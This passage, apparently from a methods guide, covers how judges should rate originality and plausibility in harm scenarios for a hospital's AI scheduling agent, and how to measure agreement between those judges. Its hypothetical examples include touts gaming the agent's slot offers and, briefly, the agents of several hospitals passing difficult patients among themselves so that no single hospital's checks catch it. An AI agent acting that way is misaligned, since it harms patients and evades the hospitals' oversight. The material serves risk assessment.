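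Saraogi, Singhee and Kumar (2026), in *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines*, did much less to hide the source. They compared five automated workflows for writing research plans, and six experts each rated five proposals with the workflow names removed. The paper describes no rewriting and no check on whether the experts could tell the workflows apart, so layout and phrasing could still have identified the workflow. Average novelty ranged from 2.17 to 4.17 out of 5. The experts also criticised some proposals as incoherent and praised others for their clear methods, so differences in writing quality may explain part of that gap.

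### Asking judges to guess the source

The simplest way to test the blinding is to have each judge go through the scenarios again after the last rating, guess whether each came from the workshop or the model, and give a reason. Asking earlier would prompt the judges to look for clues while they score. The reasons may point to wording that the editor missed.

With 12 scenarios from each method, a judge who guesses at random will get half right on average, and 17 or more of the 24 right only about 3% of the time. The 3 shared scenarios don't count because they have no right answer. Unequal numbers would let a judge score above 50% by always naming the method with more scenarios. If the organisers had kept all 24 of the model's scenarios, a judge who answered "model" every time would have been right 67% of the time.

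A score near chance is only weak evidence that judges can't tell the scenarios' source. A judge who can identify the source 65% of the time would score at least 17 out of 24 in little more than a third of tests. Pooling the judges' guesses helps, but less than the number of guesses suggests, because they all judge the same 24 scenarios.

Guesses also depend on taste. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 people tried to tell which of 50 pictures a human had made. Half got 60% or fewer right. People were 22.1 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favourite, and the effect was similar for AI-generated and human-made pictures. The same pattern appeared in an earlier experiment in which readers rated poems before guessing who wrote them.

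If the hospital's judges credit people with whichever scenarios they like, they could therefore beat chance without spotting any clues when the workshop's scenarios are better, but their accuracy would fall below 50% when the model's are better. Higher scores for the scenarios they took for human work would not prove bias either, because the judges may have liked those scenarios first and then guessed that people wrote them.

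### Planting scenarios with known answers

The organisers can plant a few control scenarios to check whether the judges read carefully and understood the scales, which guesses about the source do not show. One kind describes a documented harm, such as the agent sending one patient's details to another, and should get a high score for plausibility and a low one for originality. The other kind describes something that is impossible according to the description of the agent that every judge receives. If the description says that the agent cannot open prescriptions, for example, the scenario could have it double a patient's dose. The scenario should not contradict common sense alone, as one in which the agent hypnotises patients would, because a judge could reject it without reading the description.

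Controls need the same template as the other scenarios, or they will stand out. Liu, Dubova and colleagues put four controls in each list of about 30 ideas and excluded the 108 raters (about 10%) who failed at least half of them. Govers and colleagues included impacts unrelated to the AI system in question and replaced raters who missed them.

Excluding raters suits a crowd of a thousand better than a panel of ten. An expert who calls a documented harm original may be careless, but may also have read different papers or know that the documented case worked differently. If the organisers drop everyone who disagrees with them about the controls, the remaining judges will agree partly because of how the organisers chose them. It is safer to fix the exclusion rule in advance, ask the expert for a reason, and report the results with and without that expert's scores.

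The organisers leave the controls out of both methods' averages, but controls can still affect the other scores, because a doubtful scenario looks more plausible next to an impossible one. This should raise both methods' scores about equally and so barely affect the comparison, but it could mislead a hospital that wants to know which scenarios to take seriously.

### When the content gives the method away

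Some scenarios reveal their source however well the editor works. For example, probably only somebody who has worked at the hospital would know that its interpreters have a separate booking system. The organisers should keep such details and accept that the judges are only partly blind. Deleting the details would hide the source, but it would also remove local knowledge, which may be what the workshop is good for. Comparing only the scenarios whose source the judges could not identify would show little about what each method does best, because those scenarios would tend to be the most generic ones from each method.

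The organisers can then estimate how much recognising the source could bias the ratings. A separate group of judges rates some of the scenarios with randomly assigned labels, so that half the judges of each scenario think it came from the workshop and half think it came from the model. The organisers must tell them the truth afterwards. If the workshop label raises originality ratings by 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and the workshop's scenarios beat the model's by 0.8 points in the main study, the bias would explain only a quarter of the gap even if every judge had recognised every source. If the gap were 0.2 points, bias alone could explain all of it.

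This assumes that recognising a source affects a judge about as much as reading a label does. Chen and colleagues' poetry experiment gives that assumption some support. Readers rated poems they believed to be human differently from poems they believed to be AI-written, and the gap was about as large as the effect of telling other readers who the author was. Judges of harm scenarios may behave differently, so if the judges in a study identified most of the sources, the study should call its ratings partly blind and report the guessing results beside the scores.

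## Asking judges about originality and plausibility separately

Separate questions about originality and plausibility let the organisers see how each judge rated the two qualities. If the organisers only asked how good each scenario was, one judge might favour new but doubtful scenarios and another sound but familiar ones, and nobody could tell this from the scores. Whether to merge the two scores afterwards is a separate decision. "Originality" and "plausibility" each have several meanings, so the organisers have to define both terms in the questions.

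### New compared with what?

Originality always needs a reference point, as *Automatic Creativity Measurement in Scratch Programs Across Modalities* (2022) notes for programs in a simple coding language. Judges of harm scenarios could use at least four: what they already know, the published literature, the organisation's list of risks, and the other scenarios in the set.

How original a scenario seems can depend on what it is compared with. In the nurse's scenario, the agent moves a patient's appointment but not the interpreter, whom staff book in another system. An AI researcher on the panel has never thought about interpreters and finds this very original. A booking clerk has seen temporary staff make the same mistake by hand and finds it obvious. Suppose that nursing journals have described missed interpreters for years, but nobody has written about an AI agent causing the problem. Compared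 with the literature, the scenario is then a known harm with a new cause. Interpreters don't appear in the hospital's risk register, so compared with that, the scenario is completely new. If four other scenarios in the pool also involve interpreters, it is one of the more common entries. None of these answers is wrong, but their average would mean very little.

In *ExploreGen*, Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues (2024) used two of these reference points on the same material. They had GPT-4 list uses of facial recognition, searched about three million research papers for each use, and asked AI practitioners how familiar the uses were. Only about 12% of the uses were missing from the papers, yet the practitioners reported low familiarity with the uses in general, and especially with the missing ones. A panel of these practitioners would probably have called many uses new that researchers had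 already discussed. The literature search was also limited, because it covered only titles and abstracts. The uses classed as overlooked include checking the identity of asylum seekers, which some papers may well discuss in their main text.

The right reference point depends on what the organisers want to claim. A hospital that wants to extend its risk register should compare scenarios with the register. Researchers who want to show that a method finds harms nobody has described need to compare scenarios with the literature. Judges' own knowledge is the easiest to use because it requires no preparation, but it varies between judges.

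The other scenarios in the set are a poor reference point for either claim, because a score then depends on what else the judges happen to read. Adding 20 dull scenarios would make the rest look more original. Amabile's judges compare pieces within the set, which is enough to rank two methods. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) instead instructed its raters, who scored new uses for the cameras and sensors in cars, to judge each idea without comparing it with others they had seen. That is safer if the organisers want to know whether either method found anything new.

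Giving every judge the same reference material reduces the differences between them. For *In Need of Creative Mobile Service Ideas?*, Kuzmickaja, Wang and colleagues (2015) had two judges rate ideas for phone services that people in Finland had written down in 2006. Smartphones had since made many such ideas ordinary, so the judges first studied the specifications of two best-selling phones of 2006, the Nokia 1600 and the Nokia 6070, to judge the ideas against what phones did at the time.

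The organisers could similarly give the hospital's judges a short list of known harms from scheduling systems, compiled from the risk register, incident databases and recent papers. The list should be dated, because a scenario that is original in January may have been reported by June. Judges who know of a published case that the list omits should still score the scenario against the list, but write down the case so that the organisers can check it and correct the list for everybody.

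The organisers also need a rule for scenarios that are only partly new. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) counts a research idea as novel if it combines known elements in an unseen way or uses them in a new context. By that rule, the interpreter scenario gets some credit. Without a rule, some judges would call the scenario old because of its harm, and others would call it new because of its cause.

### Rated originality and rarity

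Some researchers skip the judges and count how often each idea occurs. *MuseScorer* (2025) gives several formulas for this. One defines the rarity of an idea as

1 − *m*/*N*

where *N* is the number of participants and *m* the number who had the idea. If two participants in 100 have an idea, its rarity is 0.98, and if only one does, it is 0.99. Other formulas treat the same difference as much larger. A score of 1/*m* doubles from 0.5 to 1, and a score that rewards only unique ideas goes from 0 to 1. In a small workshop, whether one other person happens to write down the same thought is largely luck, so these two scores are especially unstable.

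Rarity is easy to calculate and anyone can check it, but it measures originality only against the other ideas in the set, so a well-known harm scores highly if only one participant mentions it. The Scratch study points out that counting also cannot separate two ideas that have never occurred before. A slight variation on a known harm and an entirely new kind of harm would both get the maximum score. The study instead measures how far each product is, on average, from typical ones. With harm scenarios, though, a garbled or irrelevant text would be far from everything and could score very well.

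For language models, it isn't clear what *N* should be. If the organisers run their prompt once, every scenario on the de-duplicated list is unique. If they run it 100 times, the scenarios the model produces most often may turn up 80 times and look commonplace. The score therefore depends on the number of runs, which has nothing to do with the scenario itself. Repeated runs can still help check the judges' ratings. If the model produces a scenario in almost every run and the judges call it highly original, someone should search the literature again, because the model may well have learned it from there.

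*A Novel Mathematical Framework for Objective Characterization of Ideas* (2024) notes that people often use "novelty" and "originality" interchangeably, so readers comparing studies should check how each one defines them. The paper uses "novelty" for newness compared with existing solutions and "originality" for rarity within a set of ideas.

### The scales of Dean and colleagues

In *Identifying Quality, Novel, and Creative Ideas*, Dean, Hender and colleagues (2006) examined 90 studies of creativity and idea generation and found that researchers defined the same terms differently, which made findings hard to compare. Some called an idea creative if it was novel, while others also required that it would work. To fix this, they proposed four dimensions: novelty, workability, relevance and specificity. They divided each into two parts and wrote distinct descriptions for the points on each scale.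 Raters agreed well even when different people used the scales on different problems, although this evidence comes from the scales' own designers.

Kuzmickaja and colleagues summarise the definitions. An idea is workable if people can easily implement it and it breaks no known constraint. It is relevant if it applies to the stated problem and would help solve it, and specific if it is clear and worked out in detail. Novelty consists of originality and "paradigm relatedness", the degree to which an idea would change the prevailing way of doing things. An original idea is rare and also ingenious, imaginative or surprising.

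In Kuzmickaja and colleagues' version, originality runs from 1 (common and boring) through 3 (interesting, with some imagination) to 5 (surprising, ingenious and never expressed before). Paradigm relatedness runs from ideas that would leave mobile services as they are to ideas that would change how people and phones interact. The two scores are added to give a novelty score between 2 and 10.

These scales need changes before they suit harm scenarios. The top score for originality requires an idea to be both new and ingenious, but a harm can be new and dull. For example, the agent might add an extra line to appointment letters, which pushes the address below the envelope window, so the letters never arrive. This harm may be new, and the hospital would want to know about it, but nobody would call it ingenious. An originality scale for harms should therefore measure only how far an idea is from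 what is already known.

Paradigm relatedness is still useful because some scenarios change where an assessor looks for harm. Most harms on the hospital's list start with the agent's mistake inside one hospital. If the agents of three neighbouring hospitals learned to pass difficult patients to one another, no single hospital's checks would reveal anything wrong. The organisers can reserve the top of the originality scale for scenarios like this rather than ask a separate question.

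Workability is the closest of Dean's dimensions to plausibility, but ease of implementation is the wrong test for an accident because nobody intends one. Relevance works better as a filter, with someone checking before the rating starts that each scenario concerns the scheduling agent and ends in a harm. Dean and colleagues recommended measuring specificity only when a study focuses on it, and for harm scenarios the main concern is to keep specificity from influencing the plausibility score.

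### What plausibility means

A harm scenario is plausible if its starting event is possible and each later step could follow from the one before, given how the system and the organisation work. The starting event can be very rare, like the misread date format that cancels a month of kidney clinics, because its rarity affects the scenario's probability rather than its plausibility.

Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, make a similar distinction when they divide the assessment of a malicious use of AI into three stages. Plausibility is whether people can use the system for that purpose even once. Performance is how well the system does it, including how reliably, at what cost and with what advantage over other methods. Observed use is whether anybody does it in practice.

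In the scenario where touts use software to grab cancelled appointments and sell them, judges at the plausibility stage would assess whether a program could answer the agent's text message and receive a slot. Whether it would beat real patients often enough to be worth the trouble is a separate question about performance. Judges also should not lower a plausibility score because touts don't already do this, since that concerns observed use.

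Goldstein and Sastry add that plausibility doesn't require a demonstration of the exact act, since success at a closely related task can be enough. For example, a system that can design new, harmless chemical formulas might plausibly design harmful ones. They also consider a failed attempt weak evidence that something is impossible, because the system might succeed with a better prompt or an additional tool. So if a judge once tried to trick a booking agent and failed, that alone doesn't justify the lowest plausibility score. They acknowledge that no standard measurement determines when something is plausible enough, so judges still have to decide that for themselves.

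Their first stage covers only what the AI system can do. The hospital's judges also have to assess whether the touts could find customers and whether those customers could get past the reception desk. The framework deals only with deliberate misuse. For accidents, judges can ask whether the agent could produce the harm with the permissions it has.

Severity needs its own question if the hospital wants to measure it. Otherwise, some judges may raise the plausibility score of a scenario where a patient dies because they feel the hospital should take it seriously, and others may lower it because the scenario sounds melodramatic. Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024), in *Simulating Policy Impacts*, had people rate AI scenarios separately for plausibility, severity, magnitude and specificity. By specificity they meant how far a harm falls on vulnerable groups, whereas Dean and colleagues meant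 the level of detail, so the two sets of specificity scores are not comparable.

Judges should also try to ignore how well a scenario is written. *Partnering with Generative AI* told its raters to disregard writing style, length and grammar, and not to penalise unclear wording unless it prevented them from judging the idea. This is sensible, but the instruction alone may not stop a well-written scenario from seeming more believable.

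### Why detail misleads

Details can make a scenario more convincing even when they make it less probable. In 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely break off diplomatic relations in the following year. Another group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a break. The second group gave higher estimates on average, because the invasion supplied a reason for the break and so made the story easier to believe. But a break for any reason must be at least as likely as a break together with an invasion. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy.

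Harm scenarios invite the same error because they are chains of events. The scenario about the touts has five steps:

1. The touts get their own phone numbers onto the waiting list.
2. Their software replies to the agent's text before any patient does.
3. The agent gives them the slot without checking who replied.
4. They find a patient who will pay for it.
5. The reception desk lets the buyer use an appointment in somebody else's name.

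Each step sounds reasonable, and each makes the next easier to imagine. Suppose that every step has a probability of 0.8, given that the steps before it have happened. The probability of the whole chain is then

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

so the scheme would fail about two times in three. A judge who found every step convincing could easily give the scenario 4 out of 5. Plausibility is not the same as probability, but a judge's doubts about separate steps accumulate in the same way.

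Some details are not extra steps. The separate system for booking interpreters is a fact about the hospital, and a judge who knows it exists has good reason to find the scenario more plausible. Adding that the patient was a retired seamstress with three grandchildren would only make the scenario more vivid.

A shorter scenario is also not automatically better. "Touts use the agent to sell appointments" is at least as probable as the five-step version, because it also covers other routes, such as bribing a clerk. But the touts still need to get onto the waiting list and past the reception desk, and the short version leaves this out, so the judges have nothing to check. Penalising a scenario for each step it states would reward methods that produce vague scenarios.

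### Rating each step separately

A judge who rates the steps one by one is less likely to be swayed by the story. The organisers ask whether each step could happen next if everything before it has happened. The answers also show where a scenario fails. If a receptionist rates the last step 0.1 because she knows that staff check every patient's identity, the probability of the whole chain falls to about 0.04. The average of the five step scores would still be 0.66, so the organisers should not average them.

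A simpler rule is to treat a scenario as no more plausible than its least plausible step. This accounts for the identity check, but it sets only an upper limit. If five steps each have a probability of 0.8, the rule gives 0.8, while the probability of the whole chain is 0.33. The organisers can multiply only if the judges give probabilities, since multiplying scores such as 4 out of 5 has no clear meaning. Many judges will be uneasy about estimating the probability that touts can find customers. They could instead mark each step "yes", "doubtful" or "no". One "no" would rule out a scenario, and three "doubtfuls" would count as a serious weakness.

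Step-by-step rating can also make scenarios look less plausible than they are. For example, touts organised enough to get onto a waiting list probably have fast software too. If a judge forgets to assume the earlier steps have happened, and scores the software step as though anybody might be using it, the chain's score will be too low. Judges of single steps may also miss problems that only appear when the steps are combined, for instance if the agent offers slots at midnight and a later step requires a receptionist at the desk.

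The person who divides a scenario into steps also influences the result, because judges have more chances to doubt seven small steps than three large ones. The organisers can reduce this problem by dividing every scenario into the same parts, such as what starts it, what the agent does, why nobody stops it in time, and how someone is harmed.

The main drawback of rating each step is the time it takes. The hospital has 39 scenarios with five steps each, so a judge would have to give 195 ratings. At half a minute per rating, that takes more than an hour and a half, compared with about 20 minutes for rating each scenario once. A hospital with busy clinicians would do better to have judges rate every scenario as a whole, and then rate the steps only where they disagree or where the hospital is considering an expensive change.

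### Do judges mark down unfamiliar scenarios?

Ideas rated as more original are often rated as less feasible. Liu and colleagues had members of the public rate product ideas on how original they were and whether current technology could plausibly deliver them. Across all the ideas, the two ratings had a correlation of −0.74, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. The same pattern held for people's ideas and models' ideas separately.

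Experts show the tendency too. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) plots expert reviewers' scores for research proposals in Si and colleagues' study, and the more novel proposals tended to get lower feasibility scores. The link was much weaker in *InnoEval* (2026), which uses an automated system to evaluate research ideas and reports only a slight negative correlation between novelty and feasibility.

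These correlations don't show that judges mark ideas down merely because they are unfamiliar, since people who try hard to be original may produce more ideas that would not work. One of the most original ideas in Liu and colleagues' study was a phone that produces enough wind to blow a person away. Raters with no prejudice against novelty could still doubt that anyone could build it.

For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) worked with an American medical school that was inviting research proposals on diseases of the hormone system. The call drew 150 proposals. The researchers recruited 142 members of the medical faculty as evaluators and randomly assigned 15 proposals to each, producing 2,130 scores. The evaluators did not know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them. They gave each proposal a score from 1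 to 10 for its likely impact on care, patients or research.

To measure novelty without asking the evaluators, Boudreau and colleagues had a librarian label every proposal with terms from a standard medical vocabulary. They calculated what share of the possible pairs of terms in each proposal had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. A proposal that combined a familiar disease with a technique nobody had applied to it would count as more novel than one that used the usual technique.

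More novel proposals received lower scores. After adjusting for topic, length and the authors' publication records, the estimated gap between the least and most novel proposals was 2.67 points on the ten-point scale. This estimate used the 689 scores for which the researchers had enough information about the authors. The penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the least novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score. *Evaluating Novelty* (2017), on how organisations select research and development projects, similarly argues that moderately novel projects have the best chance of funding.

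Boudreau and colleagues think that evaluators misread unfamiliar work because they interpret it through what they already know. The strongest alternative explanation is that the most novel proposals really were worse. Many combinations of a disease and a technique may be missing from the literature because scientists had good reasons not to try them. The researchers could randomise who read each proposal but not how novel it was, and nobody knew the proposals' true quality. Their statistical controls make it less likely that weaker authors wrote the novel proposals, but cannot show that the ideas were equally good. They acknowledge that they can't rule out the possibility that the novel proposals were worse.

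The evaluators also scored impact rather than plausibility, so the size of the penalty does not carry over to harm scenarios. But a similar alternative explanation applies to them. A harm may be missing from incident databases because ordinary checks prevent it, and then judges are right to doubt it. That reasoning is stronger for systems that hospitals have used for 20 years than for an AI agent released last spring, which has had little time to go wrong.

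The study's other main finding is that evaluators gave lower scores to proposals close to their own field, with a gap of about 0.9 points between the closest and the most distant evaluators. This finding has firmer support because it rests on the random assignment. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that specialists notice more faults. In the hospital, a booking clerk may give scheduling scenarios lower scores than an AI researcher does, because the clerk can think of more reasons they wouldn't happen. The organisers should not dismiss such scores as resistance to new ideas.

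The Finnish phone ideas show that the more original of two lists can also be the more realistic one, at least when the test is what later happened. Kuzmickaja and colleagues compared 400 ideas from children aged 7 to 12 with 400 from adults. The children's ideas scored higher for originality, averaging 3.31 out of 5 against 2.18. The researchers searched for evidence that somebody had since brought the ideas to market, instead of asking judges whether they were workable. They found such evidence for 81% of the children's ideas and 69% of the adults'. This comparison is limited because it covers two groups rather than individual ideas, and because companies work hard to turn product ideas into reality, while nobody does that for accidents.

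The hospital can test its own judges by adding a few real but little-known incidents to the pool, and a few well-known ones with equally long chains of events. All of them happened, so none deserves a very low plausibility score. If the judges give the well-known incidents an average of 4.5 and the little-known ones 3, unfamiliarity probably explains at least part of the gap. The incidents must come from systems similar to the hospital's, because an event that was possible with one agent's permissions may be impossible with another's.

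### Two questions for the judges

A rating scale works better when the description of each score gives the judge something to check. *Towards AI as Colleagues* (2025) includes a five-point originality scale for a language-model judge, with the top score for very unique and rare ideas with high novelty. This description mostly repeats the word "original" in stronger terms, without specifying what the judge should compare the idea with.

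For the scheduling agent, the organisers could attach the dated list of known harms and the description of the agent and the hospital, and then ask:

**Originality.** How far does this scenario go beyond the harms on the attached list?

**Plausibility.** If the starting event happened, could the rest follow by the steps described, given the attached description of the agent and the hospital?

| Score | Originality | Plausibility |
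|---|---|---|
| 1 | The list already has this harm, with the same cause and steps. | The starting event or a later step cannot happen. |
| 2 | The list has it with a minor difference, such as another clinic or group of patients. | Something specific would normally stop one of the steps. |
| 3 | The list has the harm, the route to it, or both, but does not connect them in this way. | Nothing clearly blocks the scenario, but at least one step is open to serious doubt. |
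| 4 | The list has neither the harm nor the route, but both fit its existing categories. | Every step would probably follow, with only small gaps in the account. |
| 5 | The scenario needs a category that the list lacks. | Every step follows from the one before, and the judge knows of nothing that would stop it. |

The instructions should also tell judges not to lower a scenario's plausibility score because it is rare, minor, badly written or new to them. If the list includes treatment without valid consent, but with rushed staff as the cause, the interpreter scenario would score 3 for originality. A clerk who knows both booking systems might give it 5 for plausibility.

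Amabile would object to the originality column because it lets the organisers decide in advance what counts as original. A team that shares her concern can keep the attached list and describe only the two ends of the scale. The middle descriptions help most when the judges come from different fields and don't agree on what is new.

The plausibility question also needs an "outside my expertise" option. Without it, judges who don't know will tend to choose 3, and the organisers won't be able to tell ignorance from real doubt. They should leave these answers out of the average and report how many judges scored each scenario. They should also check whether judges chose this option more often for one method than for the other. If the judges skip the workshop's most technical scenarios, its average will reflect only the less technical ones.

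Judges who give a plausibility score of 1 or 2 should state which step fails and what would stop it. Someone can verify "Reception checks identity documents" at the front desk, but "I've never heard of this happening" suggests that the judge marked the scenario down for being unfamiliar. The organisers should also request reasons for a random selection of higher scores, because tired judges may otherwise give a 3 to avoid writing a reason.

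Some reasons will be wrong, as when a judge believes the booking software prompts a clerk to confirm every mass cancellation. The organisers should then give all the judges the correct fact, let them score the scenario again, and report both sets of scores. They need to check the reasons for both methods' scenarios equally carefully, because correcting only the mistakes that hurt the method they favour would bring back the bias that blinding was meant to remove.

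## Measuring how far the judges agree

Once the hospital's judges have scored the scenarios, the managers need to know how far to trust the averages. The averages are worth using if another panel of similar people would have put the scenarios in much the same order. Otherwise, the winning method may have won because of who happened to sit on the panel. Several statistics measure agreement between judges. According to ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, agreement in a single data set can be rated anywhere from poor to almost perfect depending on the statistic, so researchers who want a high figure can choose the statistic that produces one.

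### One table of scores

Suppose three judges rate four scenarios for originality on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Scenario | Researcher | Engineer | Clerk | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text messages favour quick repliers | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.67 |
| The interpreter misses the moved appointment | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.00 |
| Touts sell cancelled slots | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4.00 |
| Three hospitals' agents pass on difficult patients | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.33 |
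| Average | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

All three judges rate the last two scenarios as more original than the first two. They disagree on the order within each pair, and the clerk's ratings average one point lower than the researcher's.

The intraclass correlation divides the variance (the usual measure of spread) in these scores into three parts. *S* is the variance from the judges' shared view of how the scenarios differ. *J* is the variance from some judges scoring more harshly than others. *E* is the remaining variance, from causes such as the engineer's particular liking for the touts scenario or a lapse of attention.

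To estimate the three parts, an analyst starts with the averages. The scenarios' averages have a variance of 1.85, which the analyst multiplies by the three judges to get 5.56. The judges' averages have a variance of 0.25, which gives 1.00 when multiplied by the four scenarios. What remains in each score after allowing for its scenario and its judge has a variance of 0.56, so *E* = 0.56. This leftover variation also inflates the other two figures, so the analyst subtracts it from both:

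*S* = (5.56 − 0.56) / 3 = 1.67

*J* = (1.00 − 0.56) / 4 = 0.11

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation that comes from the scenarios. Its main forms differ in what they count as error. Here *k* is the number of judges:

| Form | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency, one judge | *S* / (*S* + *E*) | 0.75 |
| Consistency, panel average | *S* / (*S* + *E*/*k*) | 0.90 |
| Absolute agreement, one judge | *S* / (*S* + *J* + *E*) | 0.71 |
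| Absolute agreement, panel average | *S* / (*S* + (*J* + *E*)/*k*) | 0.88 |

Differences in the judges' harshness count as error in absolute agreement but not in consistency. The two figures are close here because the judges' averages differ by only a point, but they can be far apart. If one judge scores three scenarios 3, 4 and 5 and another scores them 1, 2 and 3, single-judge consistency is 1 but agreement is only 0.33. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend reporting both figures when they differ, because the gap shows that some judges score systematically higher than others.

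Consistency is enough if every judge rates every scenario and the managers only want to know which method did better, since a harsh judge lowers both methods' scores. But if the hospital plans to act on every scenario that averages at least 4 for plausibility, it needs absolute agreement, because a harsher panel would let fewer scenarios through.

Statistical software may also require the user to specify whether the judges are "random", meaning they stand in for other people like them, or "fixed", meaning they are the only judges who matter. Ten Hove and colleagues argue that "fixed" is rarely, if ever, right. "Random" fits here because the hospital wants to know what clerks and engineers think of the scenarios, not just these two people.

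*Intraclass correlations* (1979) distinguished six forms of the statistic, and later work extended the list to ten. Cseh and Jeffries report that methodologists complained in 1979 and again in 2016 that many researchers fail to tell the forms apart. Readers can't tell which form "ICC = 0.88" refers to, so a study should name it and give a confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. For the single-judge consistency of 0.75 in this small table, the 95% interval runs from 0.15 to 0.98.

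### Cronbach's alpha, Krippendorff's alpha and Kendall's W

Most studies that use Amabile's technique report Cronbach's alpha, which compares the variance of each judge's scores with the variance of the scenarios' total scores:

α = *k*/(*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the judges' variances / variance of the totals)

The three judges' variances are 1.67, 3.33 and 1.67, which add up to 6.67. The totals for the four scenarios are 5, 6, 12 and 13, and their variance is 16.67. Alpha is therefore 1.5 × (1 − 6.67/16.67) = 0.90, which equals the panel's consistency, as it always does when every judge rates every scenario. Alpha therefore describes the average of the whole panel and is not affected by differences in the judges' harshness, although many readers take it to show how well any two judges agree.

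Krippendorff's alpha compares how much judges differ about the same scenario with how much any two scores in the table differ:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

For numerical scores, Krippendorff's alpha usually measures disagreement as the squared difference between two scores. This averages 1.33 between two judges of the same scenario and 4.00 between any two of the 12 scores, so alpha is 1 − 1.33/4.00 = 0.67. This is lower than Cronbach's 0.90 partly because it describes single scores rather than panel averages, and partly because it counts differences in the judges' harshness as disagreement. Krippendorff's alpha works even if some judges skip some scenarios, so it is useful when judges have an "outside my expertise" option.

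The analyst must also choose how to measure disagreement. If the software treats the scores as unordered categories, it counts a 4 against a 5 as being as large a disagreement as a 1 against a 5, and Krippendorff's alpha for the same table drops to 0.04. That setting is suitable when judges sort scenarios into types of harm, but not when they rate them from 1 to 5.

Kendall's W uses only the order in which each judge ranks the scenarios. Adding up the three judges' ranks gives the four scenarios totals of 4, 5, 10 and 11. If the judges had nothing in common, the totals would tend to be close to their average of 7.5. W measures how far they spread out:

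W = 12*D* / (*k*²(*n*³ − *n*))

where *n* is the number of scenarios and *D* is the sum of the squared distances from the average total. Here *D* is 37, so W = 444/540 = 0.82. If the judges give tied scores, as they usually do on a five-point scale, the formula needs a correction.

W runs from 0 to 1, but judges who rank at random do not average 0. The formula below converts W into the average rank correlation between pairs of judges, which is 0 on average when they rank at random:

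average correlation = (*k*W − 1) / (*k* − 1)

Setting the correlation to 0 gives W = 1/*k*, so five judges who rank scenarios at random will average a W of 0.2, and two will average 0.5. A W of 0.71 from five judges means an average correlation of (3.55 − 1)/4, or about 0.64. For the three judges in the table, a W of 0.82 means an average correlation of 0.73. W also ignores the distances between scores. A judge who scores four scenarios 1, 2, 3 and 5 and one who scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5 have a W of 1.

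The same 12 scores give figures from 0.04 to 0.90, depending on the statistic. The organisers should choose a statistic before they see the ratings, so that they can't pick the one that gives the result they want. The single-judge and panel forms of the intraclass correlation are probably the most informative pair for comparing methods.

### How adding judges raises the figure

The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of a panel's average, *R*, from the reliability of a single judge, *r*:

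*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If *r* is 0.30, the average score from five judges has a reliability of 1.5/2.2 = 0.68, and the average from ten has a reliability of 3/3.7 = 0.81. The average becomes more reliable because the judges' random errors partly cancel out, but the judges agree with each other no better than before. If their scores roughly follow a bell curve, two judges with a reliability of 0.30 will agree about which of two scenarios is more original about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Two separate panels of ten such judges would agree about 80% of the time.

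A panel's reliability can therefore be high even when its individual judges agree weakly. In an extreme case, the 106 students who rated the science-fiction poems reached .94 as a panel, which implies a reliability of only about 0.13 for one student. The *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* gives a common set of labels for the intraclass correlation: poor below 0.5, moderate up to 0.75, good up to 0.9 and excellent above that. By these labels, judges with a reliability of 0.30 are poor individually and good as a panel of ten, but the panel figure applies only to the average of all ten ratings. If a hospital has one judge screen next month's scenarios alone, the figure that applies is 0.30.

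The formula also helps organisers decide how many judges to recruit. With *r* at 0.30, a panel needs six judges to pass Amabile's usual threshold of 0.70, ten to pass 0.80 and 21 to reach 0.90. These figures fit a textbook recommendation, quoted by Cseh and Jeffries, of five to ten judges for most purposes. If a pilot finds an *r* of 0.10, however, even ten judges reach only 0.53, and the organisers would do better to improve the questions before adding judges. The formula assumes that new judges are as good as the existing ones and make their mistakes independently, so a hospital that fills the last four places with whoever is free will gain less than the formula predicts.

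Scores need not be as reliable for comparing methods as for deciding about a single scenario. If each method has 12 scenarios, the judges' random errors partly cancel out across those scenarios as well as across the panel. The managers should be more cautious about concluding that the fourth-best scenario is better than the ninth.

### When the scenarios are too alike

All forms of the intraclass correlation compare the differences between scenarios with the differences between judges. If the scenarios barely differ, the correlation will be low even if the judges agree closely. Statisticians call this range restriction.

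Suppose two judges rate 20 scenarios for plausibility. Each gives one scenario a 3 and the rest a 4, but they choose different scenarios for the 3. Their scores match on 18 scenarios and differ by one point on the other two, yet the intraclass correlation for a single judge is −0.05, which suggests no agreement. The coefficient correctly indicates that these scores can't rank the scenarios, but it isn't evidence that the judges hold different views.

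This probably explains much of a result from Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs' Divergent Thinking Capabilities for Scientific Idea Generation with Minimal Context*. Six mathematicians rated 22 research ideas about partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as heat and pressure change over space and time. Eleven language models had written two ideas each. The experts saw the ideas in random order, without the models' names, and scored them from 1 to 10. Panel reliability was 0.823 for originality and 0.782 for clarity, but only 0.453 for feasibility. Ruan and colleagues conclude that feasibility is very hard to judge from a short description, even for specialists.

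They also published every score. The leftover variance *E*, which reflects how much the experts differed over particular ideas, was almost the same for originality (1.79) and feasibility (1.91). But the variance between ideas was 1.39 for originality and only 0.26 for feasibility. The ideas' average originality scores ranged from 2.8 to 7.0, while 20 of the 22 average feasibility scores were between 5.0 and 6.7. If the ideas had varied as much in feasibility as in originality, the same disagreement would have given a reliability of about 0.81.

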